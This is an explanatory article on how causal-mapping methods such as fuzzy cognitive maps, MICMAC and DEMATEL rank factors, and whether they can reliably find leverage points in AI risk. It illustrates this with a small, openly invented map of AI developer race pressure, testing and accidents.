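# Can expert-drawn causal maps reliably identify leverage points in AI risk?

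## What is a causal map, and what is a leverage point?

A causal map is a diagram of factors, which are things that can rise or fall, joined by arrows that run from causes to their effects. Researchers in fields from management to ecology have used such maps since the 1970s. Some build them from documents or interviews, while others bring a group of experts together to draw one. The maps appeal to decision-makers because they show many causes of a problem at once, and so seem to show where to intervene. Several methods also rank a map's factors, and people often call the top-ranked factors leverage points.

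Researchers who study AI risk have taken up causal maps partly because the worst outcomes they worry about have never happened, so there are no past cases to study, and partly because the causes are social as well as technical. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does at least as well as people on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They doubted that fault trees, a standard tool of safety engineering, would be enough alone, because an AI catastrophe would involve technical, economic, political and social events that affect one another. They recommended causal mapping among other methods, and thought it might help most with understanding competition between companies. They also warned that expert forecasts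 are especially unreliable for unprecedented events. The lack of past cases also makes it hard to check whether the experts are right.

### Factors, arrows and signs

*Causal mapping for evaluators* (Powell, Copestake and Remnant, 2023) found that writers on the subject broadly agree that an arrow means somebody believes the factor at its tail in some sense influences the factor at its head. The believed influence is usually partial, one cause among others. The arrow doesn't show how good the evidence is, so one based on twenty years of data looks the same as one based on a hunch.

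Factors need names that allow for both increases and decreases. *Systems Mapping*, a textbook chapter from MacEwan University, recommends choosing neutral things that can change, such as "amount of food in fridge" rather than "fridge."

In many maps, each arrow has a sign. A plus means a rise in the cause pushes the effect up, and a minus means it pushes the effect down. An analyst who reads that a recession led to unemployment could record a minus arrow from "recession" to "employment". In some maps, each arrow also has a strength. In a fuzzy cognitive map, as IEEE's *Fuzzy cognitive maps* defines it, strengths lie between −1 and 1, and zero means no causal link. A causal loop diagram has signs but no strengths, and people draw it mainly to show feedback.

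### An example map

For example, a small map of companies that develop AI has serious accidents as its outcome, the factor people want to change. Race pressure, the push to release a product before rivals do, reduces testing. Testing reduces undetected flaws, which cause serious accidents. Accidents increase public oversight, which slightly reduces race pressure and makes developers test more. Each arrow has a sign and a score from 0 (no effect) to 3 (a strong effect).

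| Cause | Effect | Score | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | Testing | −2 | More race pressure, less testing |
| Testing | Undetected flaws | −3 | More testing, far fewer undetected flaws |
| Undetected flaws | Serious accidents | +2 | More undetected flaws, more accidents |
| Serious accidents | Public oversight | +2 | More accidents, more oversight |
| Public oversight | Race pressure | −1 | More oversight, slightly less race pressure |
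| Public oversight | Testing | +2 | More oversight, more testing |

The map is made up, not drawn by an expert, and its scores are not estimates of anything. It has only five factors and six arrows, so readers can check each ranking method's results by hand.

The arrows lead from testing to flaws, accidents, oversight and back to testing. A closed path like this is a feedback loop. A loop counteracts a change if the product of its signs is negative and amplifies it if the product is positive. This loop has one minus sign, so it counteracts changes: more accidents lead to more oversight, then more testing, then fewer flaws and fewer accidents. The map's only other loop takes a longer path through race pressure and has three minus signs, so it also counteracts changes. A fuller map of a race between developers would probably include an amplifying loop, since each company's haste gives the others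 a reason to hurry.

Loops also limit the choice of method, because a Bayesian network, which attaches probabilities to a map, cannot contain one. *Beyond DAGs* (Osoba and Kosko, 2019) presents fuzzy cognitive maps as a way to model feedback directly.

### Axelrod's maps of political elites

The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave the method its first full treatment in *Structure of Decision* (1976). He used the term "cognitive map", which the psychologist Edward Tolman had introduced in the 1940s for the layout of a maze that a rat seems to carry in its head. Axelrod's maps recorded the causal beliefs that politicians had stated about a policy problem. He wanted to find out whether politicians act on those beliefs, and perhaps to forecast what they would do next.

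I. N. Gallhofer's review of the book, written soon afterwards and available online from the Dutch statistical society VVSOR (2020), describes the procedure. A coder breaks each causal assertion in a document into a cause, a link and an effect. The causes are mostly policy options, the effects are mostly things the politician wants, and the links are positive, negative or neutral. The coder then joins the assertions into one map and works out each option's total effect on the politician's goals. A consistent politician picks an option whose total effect is positive.

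The calculation requires only the signs of the arrows. Multiplying the signs along a path gives the direction of the effect along that path, and if all the paths have the same sign, so does the total effect. In the example map, public oversight affects accidents by two paths, one through testing and the other through race pressure and then testing. Both are negative, so more oversight means fewer accidents. But an expert who thought that developers would rush to release before new rules took effect would put a plus on the arrow from oversight to race pressure. The two paths would then have opposite signs, and the signs alone could not show whether oversight reduces accidents.

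Gallhofer also saw a problem in that several options may all have a positive total effect. In the example map, less race pressure, more testing and more oversight would each reduce accidents, so an official who can pursue only one of them can't tell from the signs which to choose. To rank factors, an analyst needs numbers or some substitute, which fuzzy cognitive maps, structural matrix analysis and Bayesian networks supply in different ways.

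The case studies in Axelrod's book range from a British committee's deliberations in 1918 to the control of the oceans, and most of them concern what particular people thought. Powell and colleagues distinguish between mapping what people believe about causes and mapping the causes themselves. They place fuzzy cognitive maps, which Bart Kosko derived from Axelrod's work in 1986, mostly in the second category, because users in practice want predictions about the world. People looking for leverage points also need to know about the causes themselves. A map can accurately record an expert's beliefs and still be a poor guide to what would happen if somebody acted on it.

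### How a group draws a map

Experts can also draw a map directly. In the procedure Koessler and Schuett describe, a group brainstorms events relevant to the problem, sorts them into clusters, draws arrows between the events, and then searches the whole map for central events, feedback loops and other patterns. Their example is a project to connect renewable energy to a local electricity grid. Missed deadlines, rising energy prices and tenants who do not sign up could all add to the project's costs, so the map might show that cost overruns are a main concern.

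A whiteboard and sticky notes are enough to draw a causal map. Software lets people take part remotely and anonymously, which might allow experts from rival AI companies to work on the same map. Either way, the map is qualitative and gives no likelihoods. To get probabilities or the strengths of the causal links, the organisers have to ask the experts further questions, a procedure known as elicitation.

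It is not always clear whose view a group's map represents. If the members argued their way to a consensus, the map plausibly shows what the group thinks. Powell and colleagues are more doubtful about maps that an analyst later combines from individual ones, because the result may be a view that no member holds. Axelrod's coders had a similar problem on a smaller scale when a text made several claims about the same two factors, and Gallhofer complained that Axelrod's book did not fully explain how to merge those claims into one arrow.

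### Three meanings of leverage

The systems analyst Donella Meadows did much to popularize the term "leverage point". *Leverage Points* defines these as places in a complex system "where a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything". Meadows ranked twelve kinds of place, from constants such as taxes and standards at the weak end to the power to step outside a paradigm at the strong end. Her ranking compares types of intervention and does not order the factors in any particular map.

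Meadows also thought that people often find the right place and then push the wrong way. *Stop Using Leverage Points*, a newsletter essay critical of the term, retells two of the examples. Jay Forrester, who built early computer models of cities and economies, named economic growth as a leverage point, and most people instinctively want more of it. Meadows came to believe that a system sometimes needs slower growth, or none. Forrester's work on cities similarly implied that reducing the amount of subsidised housing would be better, because housing without new jobs raised unemployment. A ranking of factors is therefore of little use if the signs on the arrows are wrong.

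In work with causal maps, "leverage point" covers three properties. One is being well connected. Measures of this are called centrality measures, and an analyst can compute them from the arrows alone. In the example map, testing and public oversight each touch three arrows and every other factor touches two, so those two rank highest by a simple count.

Having a large effect on the outcome is different from having many connections. The factor "undetected flaws" touches only two arrows, but it probably has a large effect because every path to serious accidents runs through it.

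A leverage point should also be a factor that some actor can change at reasonable cost. Undetected flaws are a poor candidate because nobody can remove a flaw without first finding it, which is the purpose of testing. A regulator can require more testing. Race pressure is harder to change because no single developer controls it.

A factor should count as a leverage point only if a feasible change in it would shift the outcome a lot. The number of connections a factor has is at best a clue to that. Some map-makers have distinguished highly connected or influential factors from those that people can change. Powell and colleagues recount that in 1977 Michel Bougon and co-workers mapped the beliefs of members of the Utrecht Jazz Orchestra. They picked out the factors with many outgoing or incoming arrows, then discussed separately which factors the musicians might be able to influence. Researchers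 at CECAN, a British centre for policy evaluation, built maps with people from government, business and the voluntary sector, and listed highly influential factors separately from potential policy levers.

In practice, analysts commonly identify leverage points more loosely. *Screening potential leverage points in complex systems*, a 2026 conference abstract, states that there is no transparent way to identify potential leverage points from causal loop diagrams, and that analysts rely on narrative, rules of thumb or opaque software. It proposes a screening method that yields candidate leverage points.

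*Stop Using Leverage Points* describes researchers working for a development agency who drew elaborate causal loop diagrams of systems in an African country and picked out high-influence variables as leverage points. To put these into practice, they cut out parts of the maps and redrew them as straight chains of results, which removed the loops. Doing the same to the example map would leave a chain from testing through flaws to accidents. It would omit the feedback in which fewer accidents weaken oversight, which lets testing slip back. Unless someone held testing at its new level, the chain would overstate the gain from more testing.

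### Repeatability and accuracy

"Reliable" also has two meanings here. A method is repeatable if it gives the same ranking when the same experts redraw the map, a different group draws it, or another analyst does the calculation. It is accurate if the ranking matches the effects that interventions would have. Any two people who count arrows on the example map will agree that testing and public oversight tie for first place, but their agreement is no evidence about how to prevent accidents. Poor repeatability does count against accuracy, because if two groups rank the same factors differently for the same outcome, at least one of the rankings is wrong.

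Each property therefore needs its own test, and early evidence for the method shows that the two are easy to confuse. Gallhofer judged Axelrod's figures for agreement in coding texts satisfactory, but these measure repeatability, and only for the step from text to map. The book's chapter on Syria's intervention in Jordan in 1970 looks more like a test of accuracy. Experts had drawn a map for a hypothetical crisis before the real one happened, and it corresponded strikingly to an expert map of the real events. This suggests that the experts had anticipated how they would explain the crisis, which is impressive, but the test still compared one expert map with another. Nobody varied a factor to see whether the outcome changed.

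A direct test of accuracy requires changing something shown on the map and measuring the result. No such measurements exist for an AI catastrophe, so the evidence on accuracy has to come mostly from other fields, where people have run such tests.

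## How does a fuzzy cognitive map rank factors?

Analysts rank the factors in a fuzzy cognitive map by simulation. They hold one factor at a chosen level and use the strengths on the arrows to calculate, step by step, how the others respond. Repeating this for each factor shows which ones change the outcome most.

The first published fuzzy cognitive map appeared in a 1986 paper by the engineer Bart Kosko. Osoba and Kosko recount that it drew on a 1982 newspaper editorial about peace in the Middle East by the former American diplomat Henry Kissinger, and that its factors included Islamic fundamentalism, Soviet imperialism and the strength of the Lebanese government. The word "fuzzy" comes from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. In these maps a factor can be partly present, and one factor can partly cause another.

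### The update rule

Each factor has a value, and the analyst recalculates all the values together at every step. To find a factor's next value, the analyst multiplies the current value of each of its causes by the strength of the connecting arrow and adds up the products. The total then goes through a squashing function, which keeps the result within a fixed range:

*x*ⱼ(*t* + 1) = *f*( Σᵢ *x*ᵢ(*t*) · *w*ᵢⱼ )

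Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the value of factor *i* at step *t*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from factor *i* to factor *j*, and *f* is the squashing function.

The simplest squashing function is a threshold, which gives 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise, so every factor is either on or off. The logistic curve, a common sigmoid (S-shaped) function, is a smooth version with values between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) gives values between −1 and 1. Some analysts use a linear rule without squashing, which is easy to calculate by hand, but its values can grow without limit if the map has a strong amplifying loop.

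The choice of function affects what a map can express. If the factors in the example map are only on or off, switching race pressure on has no effect on accidents. Race pressure pushes testing down, but testing is already off, so no flaws appear. Kosko's 1986 paper proposed pairing each factor with its opposite. A "lack of testing" factor would let race pressure switch accidents on, but pairing every factor doubles the number of factors. With tanh, a value can fall below zero, which an analyst can read as "less than usual".

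### Fixed points, cycles and clamping

The analyst repeats the calculation until a pattern emerges. The values may stop changing (a fixed point) or repeat in the same sequence (a limit cycle). In some maps the values do neither and behave chaotically, so the map gives no usable answer.

Osoba and Kosko illustrate a repeating cycle with a map of dolphin behavior. It has five on/off factors: a threat such as a shark, clustering, running away, fatigue and rest. When a shark appears, the dolphins cluster and run away at the next step, then tire, then rest. Resting attracts a shark again, which returns the map to its starting state after four steps. The map therefore predicts that attacks come and go.

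To model a shark that keeps up the chase, the analyst clamps the threat, which means keeping it on at every step regardless of the update rule. The map then settles into a different cycle of three steps, in which the dolphins cluster, run and tire but never rest. Analysts also use clamping to evaluate policies. To evaluate a policy of more testing, for instance, they run the map with testing held high throughout.

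A one-off change to a factor often has no lasting effect, because many maps end in the same state wherever they start. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* (2026) reports a condition that guarantees this for maps using the standard logistic curve. If the square root of the sum of the squared link strengths is below 4, the map has exactly one fixed point. For the example map, with the strengths below, this value is about 1.5. An analyst who put a scenario only into the starting values of such a map would get the same final answer for every scenario. The review recommends a newer rule that mixes each factor's starting value back in at every step, so the scenario still affects the result.

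### Running the example map

Multiplying the example map's scores by 0.3, an arbitrary choice, gives strengths between −0.9 and +0.9. The arrow from race pressure to testing becomes −0.6, testing to flaws −0.9, flaws to accidents +0.6, accidents to oversight +0.6, oversight to race pressure −0.3, and oversight to testing +0.6. Every factor starts at zero, which represents its usual level.

Clamping race pressure at 1 under the linear rule lowers testing to −0.6 at the first step. Flaws rise to 0.54 at the second (−0.6 × −0.9) and accidents to 0.32 at the third. Accidents then bring more oversight, which restores some testing, and by the seventh step accidents have dropped to 0.26. After a few smaller swings they settle at 0.27. Without this feedback they would have stayed at 0.32.

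With flaws clamped at 1, accidents settle at 0.6, the strength of the single arrow between them. With testing clamped at 1, flaws settle at −0.9 and accidents at −0.54. With oversight clamped at 1, the direct arrow raises testing by 0.6 and lower race pressure raises it by another 0.18, so testing settles at 0.78 and accidents at −0.42. Under the tanh rule, effects travel along the same arrows, but the result is compressed at every step.

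| Factor clamped at 1 | Accidents, linear rule | Accidents, tanh rule |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected flaws | +0.60 | +0.54 |
| Testing | −0.54 | −0.41 |
| Public oversight | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| Race pressure | +0.27 | +0.24 |

The sign gives the direction of the effect and the size gives the rank. The factors ranked in the same order under both rules, with undetected flaws first. When ranked by number of arrows instead, testing and oversight tied for first and undetected flaws tied for last.

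### Why the nearest cause comes first

The factors rank by their distance from accidents, closest first. Flaws are one arrow away, testing is two, and oversight and race pressure are each at least three. Distance matters mostly because the effect along a path is the product of the strengths on it, and each strength below 1 makes that product smaller. Osoba and Kosko prove a general version of this for a single path without loops. The influence of the first factor on the last is the product of the strengths and the slopes of the squashing functions along the path, and they conclude that the size of this influence can only shrink as the chain grows longer. That conclusion also requires the slopes to be no greater than 1, which holds for tanh and the standard logistic curve but not for very steep curves.

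A distant factor can still rank first if it has several paths to the outcome. If the arrow from oversight to testing scored 3 instead of 2, oversight would overtake testing under the linear rule, at −0.58 to testing's −0.54. It could never do so under tanh, because oversight affects accidents only through testing, and tanh keeps testing below 1, the level at which the analyst clamps it directly.

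The ranking therefore depends a good deal on the arithmetic, and it is not an expert finding that causes close to an accident matter most. The calculation also assumes that someone could push every factor equally far. Undetected flaws rank first because the analyst set them to 1 by hand, which no company or regulator can do directly.

Kosko's 1986 paper also contained a rule that needs no simulation and does not penalise distance. Tyrovolas, Kallimanis and Stylios (2024) restate it in *Advancing Explainable AI with Causal Analysis in Large-Scale Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*. A path is as strong as its weakest arrow, and the total effect of one factor on another is the strength of the strongest path between them. If we ignore signs, all four factors in the example map tie at 0.6 under this rule, whereas the other calculation gives them a clear order. They tie because every path to accidents ends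 with the 0.6 arrow from flaws, and each factor has a path with no weaker arrow.

Some published rankings do not measure effects on an outcome. *A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems* (Moschoyiannis, Elia and colleagues, 2016) describes a workshop on the Humber region of England, which was moving towards an economy that uses biofuels and other plant-based products. Thirteen people from industry, local government and non-governmental organisations chose factors, agreed on the signs of the arrows and described their strengths in words. The researchers ran the map to a fixed point and ranked the factors by their own final values. Five factors came near the top under both a linear and a sigmoid rule: bio-based energy production, by-products, feedstock availability, competitiveness and jobs.

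A factor gets a high final value when the rest of the map pushes it up, whether or not changing that factor would affect anything else. Jobs, for example, look more like a goal of the policy than a way to achieve it. The researchers later turned to other methods for finding levers, partly because the choice of squashing function often changed the results more than changes to the map did.

### Averaging several experts' maps

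Experts rarely draw the same map, and Kosko combines their maps by averaging them arrow by arrow. The analyst lists every factor that appears in any map and turns each map into a table with one row and one column per factor. Each cell contains the strength of the arrow from the row's factor to the column's factor. If an expert left a factor out, its row and column in that expert's table contain only zeros. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the tables, cell by cell, with weights that add up to one. Osoba and Kosko use equal weights by default but suggest that the weights could reflect test scores or the experts' past accuracy.

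*Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes* (Panda and Kosko, 2025) averages three experts' maps with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Two of the experts gave one arrow its full strength of 1, but the third left out the factor at its tail. That omission counts as a zero, so the averaged arrow has a strength of only 0.7. The procedure treats an expert who forgot a factor, or knew nothing about it, the same as one who believes it has no effect.

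Suppose a second expert draws the same example map but leaves out race pressure. Averaging the two maps with equal weights halves the strength of every arrow to or from race pressure, and its effect on accidents falls from 0.27 to 0.14 under the linear rule. This could matter for AI risk, where a machine learning engineer and a competition economist might well list different factors.

Averaging experts' maps can hide disagreements about direction. If one expert thinks that oversight eases race pressure and another thinks, equally strongly, that it makes developers rush, the two arrows cancel to zero. The averaged map then looks as if both experts saw no link, although a regulator would want to know about the dispute. Osoba and Kosko point out that pairing factors with their opposites, as in the 1986 paper, keeps both arrows in the map.

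Averaging can also produce behaviour that none of the contributors' maps had. *The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026) tested whether language models could draw maps from text, using a newspaper essay about ChatGPT that Kissinger had written with colleagues. The model first listed the nouns in the essay, then picked out those that could rise or fall, and then looked for causal links between them, quoting the text as evidence. Google's Gemini drew a map of 15 factors and OpenAI's ChatGPT one of 20. The average of the two maps had 24 factors, and it had new repeating cycles as well as cycles from one of the original maps. Powell and colleagues' concern that a combined map may show a view nobody holds therefore applies to its predictions as well as its arrows.

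Averaging the experts' maps cannot add a factor that every expert has missed. Panda and Kosko propose adding an unnamed "phantom" factor to each map and adjusting its arrows until the map's cycle matches the one seen in the real system. This method requires a known pattern to match, and there is none for an AI catastrophe.

### What the numbers mean

A fuzzy value measures how far something is the case, so a value of 0.27 for accidents does not mean a 27% chance of an accident, or 27% more accidents. In a forecast of a 20% chance of light rain, 20% is a probability and "light" is a matter of degree. Osoba and Kosko describe the output of their maps as patterns instead of numerical predictions. In their map of US-China relations, they therefore warn against reading the share of scenarios that ended in war as a probability of war.

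The map that Gemini drew from Kissinger's essay, for example, settled into a four-step cycle, which Panda and colleagues read as a forecast that generative AI will grow in waves. In their reading, people first use it widely and human knowledge grows. This helps leaders govern ethically but also brings risks. Misinformation then spreads while education improves, and finally wide use returns without the ethical leadership. The cycle gives the order of events but no dates, because its steps have no fixed length. Longer cycles can be very hard to interpret.

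The experts' arrows describe how a rise or fall in one factor affects another, but *Short-term Cognitive Networks, Flexible Reasoning and Nonsynaptic Learning* (2018) points out that a factor's next value depends on the current levels of its causes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a level of flaws that has not changed for years would therefore push accidents up at every step. Treating zero as the usual level removes most of the problem, because every value is then a departure from normal. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* mentions a revised version of the method in which values represent changes from the starting state.

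### Reasoning from effects back to causes

People often want to reason from effects back to causes. After an accident, an investigator would ask which factor was responsible. This is hard to answer with a fuzzy cognitive map, partly because the squashing function discards information. A threshold turns totals of 0.1 and 5 into the same 1, so nobody can recover the total from the result.

Different causes can also lead to the same effect. Under the linear rule, accidents in the example map settle at 0.27 both when race pressure is at 1 and when flaws are at 0.45. In the dolphin map, a shark that finds rested dolphins and one that finds tired dolphins lead to the same four-step cycle, so someone who saw only the cycle could not tell which had happened.

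An analyst can try every possible starting state and note which ones lead to the observed result. This is easy with five on/off factors, which have 32 combinations, but thirty factors have more than a billion. Even a complete search gives only a list of possible causes. To say which was most likely, the analyst would need to know how common each starting state is, and a fuzzy cognitive map does not contain that information.

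### The case for the method

Advocates of fuzzy cognitive maps mostly compare them with Bayesian networks, and their main argument is that the maps can include feedback. Osoba and Kosko argue that large social systems are full of loops, so a method that forbids loops leaves out much of what drives those systems' behavior. The example map supports this to some extent, since leaving out the feedback increased the effect of race pressure on accidents.

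They also argue that fuzzy cognitive maps are easier to combine than Bayesian networks. One expert might draw an arrow from testing to oversight, because test results alert regulators, while another draws it from oversight to testing. Each map may be free of loops, but their average has one, so it is not a valid Bayesian network. Fuzzy cognitive maps allow loops, so the average of two is always another fuzzy cognitive map.

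Running a fuzzy map takes little computation because each step needs only multiplication, addition and squashing, whereas exact calculation in a Bayesian network can become unmanageable as the network grows. However, Kosko's weakest-arrow rule seems to require searching every path, which Tyrovolas and colleagues found took nearly two hours for 13 factors when every factor affected every other. Their faster algorithm handled 1,000 factors in under eleven minutes. Speed hardly matters with any of these methods for a map the size of the example.

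The method also requires less from the experts. Osoba and Kosko say that experts find it hard to give exact strengths, and that the same person may give different ones on different days. Experts agree more readily on signs, so an analyst can collect only pluses, minuses and blanks and average them to get the strengths. If seven of ten experts draw a plus and three draw nothing, the averaged arrow has a strength of 0.7. But that number measures agreement, so ten experts who all believed in the same weak effect would give it a strength of 1.

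The user of a Bayesian network can give each factor a table of probabilities that depends only on its direct causes. Together, these tables determine the joint probability distribution, meaning the probability of every combination of values for all the factors. Osoba and Kosko therefore overstate one burden of using these networks when they write that the user must first state the joint distribution. They do accept that Bayesian networks give precise probabilities, which fuzzy cognitive maps do not.

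## How does structural matrix analysis rank factors?

Structural matrix analysis ranks factors without simulation. A group scores how strongly each factor directly influences every other factor, enters the scores in a table, and ranks the factors by adding up the rows and columns. The best-known version is called MICMAC, from a French phrase that means roughly "cross-impact matrix, multiplication applied to a ranking". Duperrin and Godet (1973) set out the approach in *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d'un système*, using nuclear energy as their worked case. They argued that economic forecasts usually relied on a few measured quantities, although the processes being forecast involved many qualitative factors.

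### Filling in the table

*Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, a futures-research handbook chapter by Arcade, Godet and colleagues, describes the procedure. The group first lists the factors, normally no more than 80, and writes a glossary so that everybody uses each name in the same way. It then asks whether each factor directly influences each of the others. The group scores an influence 1 if it is weak, 2 if it is average and 3 if it is strong, and leaves the matrix cell empty if there is none. With 70 factors this comes to almost 5,000 questions, which take a seminar of two or three days to answer. Usually about a fifth of the cells get a score.

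At this stage, the group leaves out influences that run through another factor on the list, because these are indirect. It also leaves out pairs of factors that move together only because a third factor drives both. This second rule guards against mistaking correlation for causation, but only if someone in the group has thought of the third factor.

The example map already has scores from 0 to 3, so its table only needs the signs removed. A factor's row shows what it influences, and its column shows what influences it.

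| | Race pressure | Testing | Flaws | Accidents | Oversight | **Influence** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| Testing | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | **3** |
| Undetected flaws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | **2** |
| Serious accidents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | **2** |
| Public oversight | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **3** |
| **Dependence** | **1** | **4** | **3** | **2** | **2** | **12** |

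A factor's influence is the sum of its row, and its dependence is the sum of its column. Testing and oversight have the most direct influence, with 3 each. Testing is also the most dependent factor, with 4, because both race pressure and oversight act on it.

### The four quadrants

The analyst plots each factor by dependence on the horizontal axis and influence on the vertical axis, then divides the chart into quadrants around the middle of the points. In the example map, the average is 2.4 on both axes.

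Factors with high influence and low dependence are driving factors, and public oversight is the only one here. Arcade and colleagues call driving factors the most crucial elements, but add that many lie in the system's environment, where the people doing the study cannot control them. An influential factor that they cannot control would not be a leverage point.

Relay factors, such as testing, have high influence and high dependence. They make a system unstable because a change to one spreads to other factors and can come back to strengthen or cancel the original change. Dependent factors, such as undetected flaws, have low influence and high dependence, and analysts interpret them as results of the rest of the system.

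Autonomous factors have low influence and low dependence, and analysts tend to treat them as marginal. Race pressure and serious accidents both fall into this quadrant. This is odd because serious accidents are the outcome, and race pressure raised them by 0.27 in the fuzzy calculation. The dividing lines are crude with only five factors, but a large table could also place a factor with one important effect in this quadrant.

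### Counting indirect paths

A factor with few arrows can still matter if its arrows lead to influential factors. To include these indirect effects, MICMAC analysts multiply the table by itself. If the table held only zeros and ones, each cell of the result would give the number of two-arrow paths from one factor to another. Multiplying by the original table again would count three-arrow paths, and so on. With scores from 0 to 3, each path adds the product of its scores to the cell.

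There is a short way to get the new row sums by hand. For each arrow that leaves a factor, multiply its score by the previous influence of the factor at its head, then add up the results:

*rᵢ*(*p*) = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ · *rⱼ*(*p* − 1)

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the score of the arrow from factor *i* to factor *j*, and *rᵢ*(*p*) is the influence of factor *i* at the *p*-th power of the table. Race pressure has one arrow, which goes to testing and has a score of 2. Testing has a direct influence of 3, so race pressure's influence at the second power is 2 × 3 = 6. Oversight's influence at the second power is 1 × 2 through race pressure plus 2 × 3 through testing, for a total of 8.

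| Factor | Direct | 2nd power | 5th power | 9th power | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public oversight | 3 | 8 | 96 | 3,168 | 1 |
| Testing | 3 | 6 | 96 | 3,168 | 2 |
| Serious accidents | 2 | 6 | 72 | 2,592 | 3 |
| Race pressure | 2 | 6 | 72 | 2,304 | 4 |
| Undetected flaws | 2 | 4 | 72 | 2,496 | 5 |

The numbers grow without limit, so only their order matters. Arcade and colleagues report that the order generally becomes stable once paths of four or five arrows are counted, and that the MICMAC software therefore stops at the ninth power. The order takes much longer to settle in the example map. At the ninth power, oversight and testing tie, and race pressure is last. The final order holds permanently only from the 39th power. The map has just two loops, one of four arrows and one of five, and influence travels around them in pulses that die away slowly. A table of 70 factors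 would have far more loops, so its order should settle sooner.

Indirect paths can change a ranking substantially. Arcade and colleagues describe a study of an African country that covered 65 factors. Economic management capacity ranked first with or without indirect paths, but including them moved the results of public development aid from tenth to third and the productivity of investment from third to tenth. Arcade and colleagues regard such shifts as a benefit of the method because they reveal hidden factors.

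### Why undetected flaws come last

Undetected flaws rank last here but ranked first in the fuzzy map, although the arrows and scores are the same. The main reason is that the fuzzy calculation measured only effects on serious accidents, whereas MICMAC calculates a factor's influence by adding up its whole row, so an effect on race pressure counts as much as an equal effect on accidents.

Accidents, race pressure and undetected flaws each have a single outgoing arrow with a score of 2, so their ranks depend entirely on where those arrows lead. The arrow from accidents leads to oversight, which has the most influence. The arrow from race pressure leads to testing, which has the second most, and the arrow from flaws leads to accidents. Flaws get no extra weight for directly causing the harm. Accidents, which are the harm itself, rank third, above race pressure, because they prompt oversight,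 but causing accidents to increase oversight would make no sense.

The matrix also omits the arrows' signs, so changing the arrow from oversight to race pressure from minus to plus would leave every number in both tables the same. In the fuzzy map, the loop through oversight weakened the effect of race pressure, but in MICMAC the same loop adds to the influence of every factor in the loop. At the fourth power, 24 of testing's 36 points are its influence on itself through flaws, accidents and oversight, although with the signs restored that influence counteracts the original change in testing.

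A high rank therefore means that a change to the factor would spread widely through the map. It does not show whether the change would reduce accidents, or by how much.

### Close relatives of MICMAC

The German biochemist Frederic Vester used a similar table, often called an influence matrix, but worked only with the direct scores. He measured how active a factor was by dividing its row sum by its column sum, and how critical it was by multiplying the two. In the example map, testing is the most critical factor, with 3 × 4 = 12, and flaws are the least active. Race pressure, which MICMAC treats as marginal, is the most active, with 2 ÷ 1 = 2, because so little acts on it.

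DEMATEL, short for Decision Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory, also dates from the 1970s. Its users add up all the powers of the table instead of picking one. To stop the sum from growing without limit, they first divide every score by the largest row sum. Settanni, Heijungs and Srai (2022), in *Where have all the equations gone?*, give the total as

*T* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

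where *A* is the table after that division and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Longer paths count for less, as they did in the fuzzy map. For the example map, total influence comes to 5.12 for oversight, 4.39 for testing, 4.08 for accidents, 3.59 for race pressure and 3.39 for flaws, the same order that MICMAC finally reaches.

Flaws come last in the DEMATEL ranking when the analyst adds up whole rows of the table. If the analyst reads only the column for accidents, flaws and testing tie for first place with 1.10, followed by oversight with 0.98 and race pressure with 0.73. Apart from the tie, that is the fuzzy map's order. So most of the disagreement between the two methods comes from ranking factors by their effect on everything rather than on accidents alone.

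Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance method keeps the direction of each influence and does not rank factors. The experts give each factor a few possible states, such as low, medium and high, then judge how far each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. A scenario consists of one state for every factor. Ross and Ross (2026) give the test for consistency in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*. For each factor, the analyst adds up the scores that the other factors' states in the scenario give to each of its possible states. The scenario is consistent if every factor is already in its highest-scoring state, or ties for it.

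Suppose each factor in the example map is either high or low, and a low cause has the opposite effect of a high one. High oversight favours low race pressure, high testing, few flaws and few accidents, but few accidents favour low oversight. Low oversight leads to many accidents, which favour high oversight. None of the 32 possible scenarios is consistent, because both loops counteract change. If a government kept oversight high regardless of the other factors, one scenario would be consistent, and it has few accidents.

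Real applications are much bigger. Ross and Ross applied the method to Germany's energy transition up to 2050, using a language model to play the experts. Their 15 factors, with three states each, give more than 14 million scenarios, so they simulated a large number of paths through them instead of listing every consistent scenario. They caution that a scenario can pass the consistency test without making a fully coherent story. The method can show which futures are consistent when one factor is fixed, but an analyst looking for leverage points has to compare those futures to see what fixing it achieved.

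### The trouble with multiplying scores

The scores in these tables are ordinal, so a 3 means a stronger influence than a 2, but nobody has established that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Multiplying the scores treats a strong influence as exactly three times a weak one. Settanni and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this produces numbers with no basis.

In the example map, the final MICMAC ranking changes if the analyst codes weak, average and strong as 1, 3 and 9, even though the experts' judgements and the order of the scores stay the same. Testing replaces oversight at the top, race pressure overtakes accidents, and flaws stay last.

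Settanni and colleagues answer the objection by saying that these methods emphasise the pattern of arrows more than the values on them. Replacing every score with a 1 does remove the ordinal scores, but it also changes the ranking in the example map. Oversight stays first, but accidents come second and flaws third, ahead of testing and race pressure. The scores therefore affect the ranking more than this reply suggests. Settanni and colleagues also found that MICMAC's early literature did not always make clear whether analysts should multiply the scores or just ones and zeros, so two people could follow the method and get different answers.

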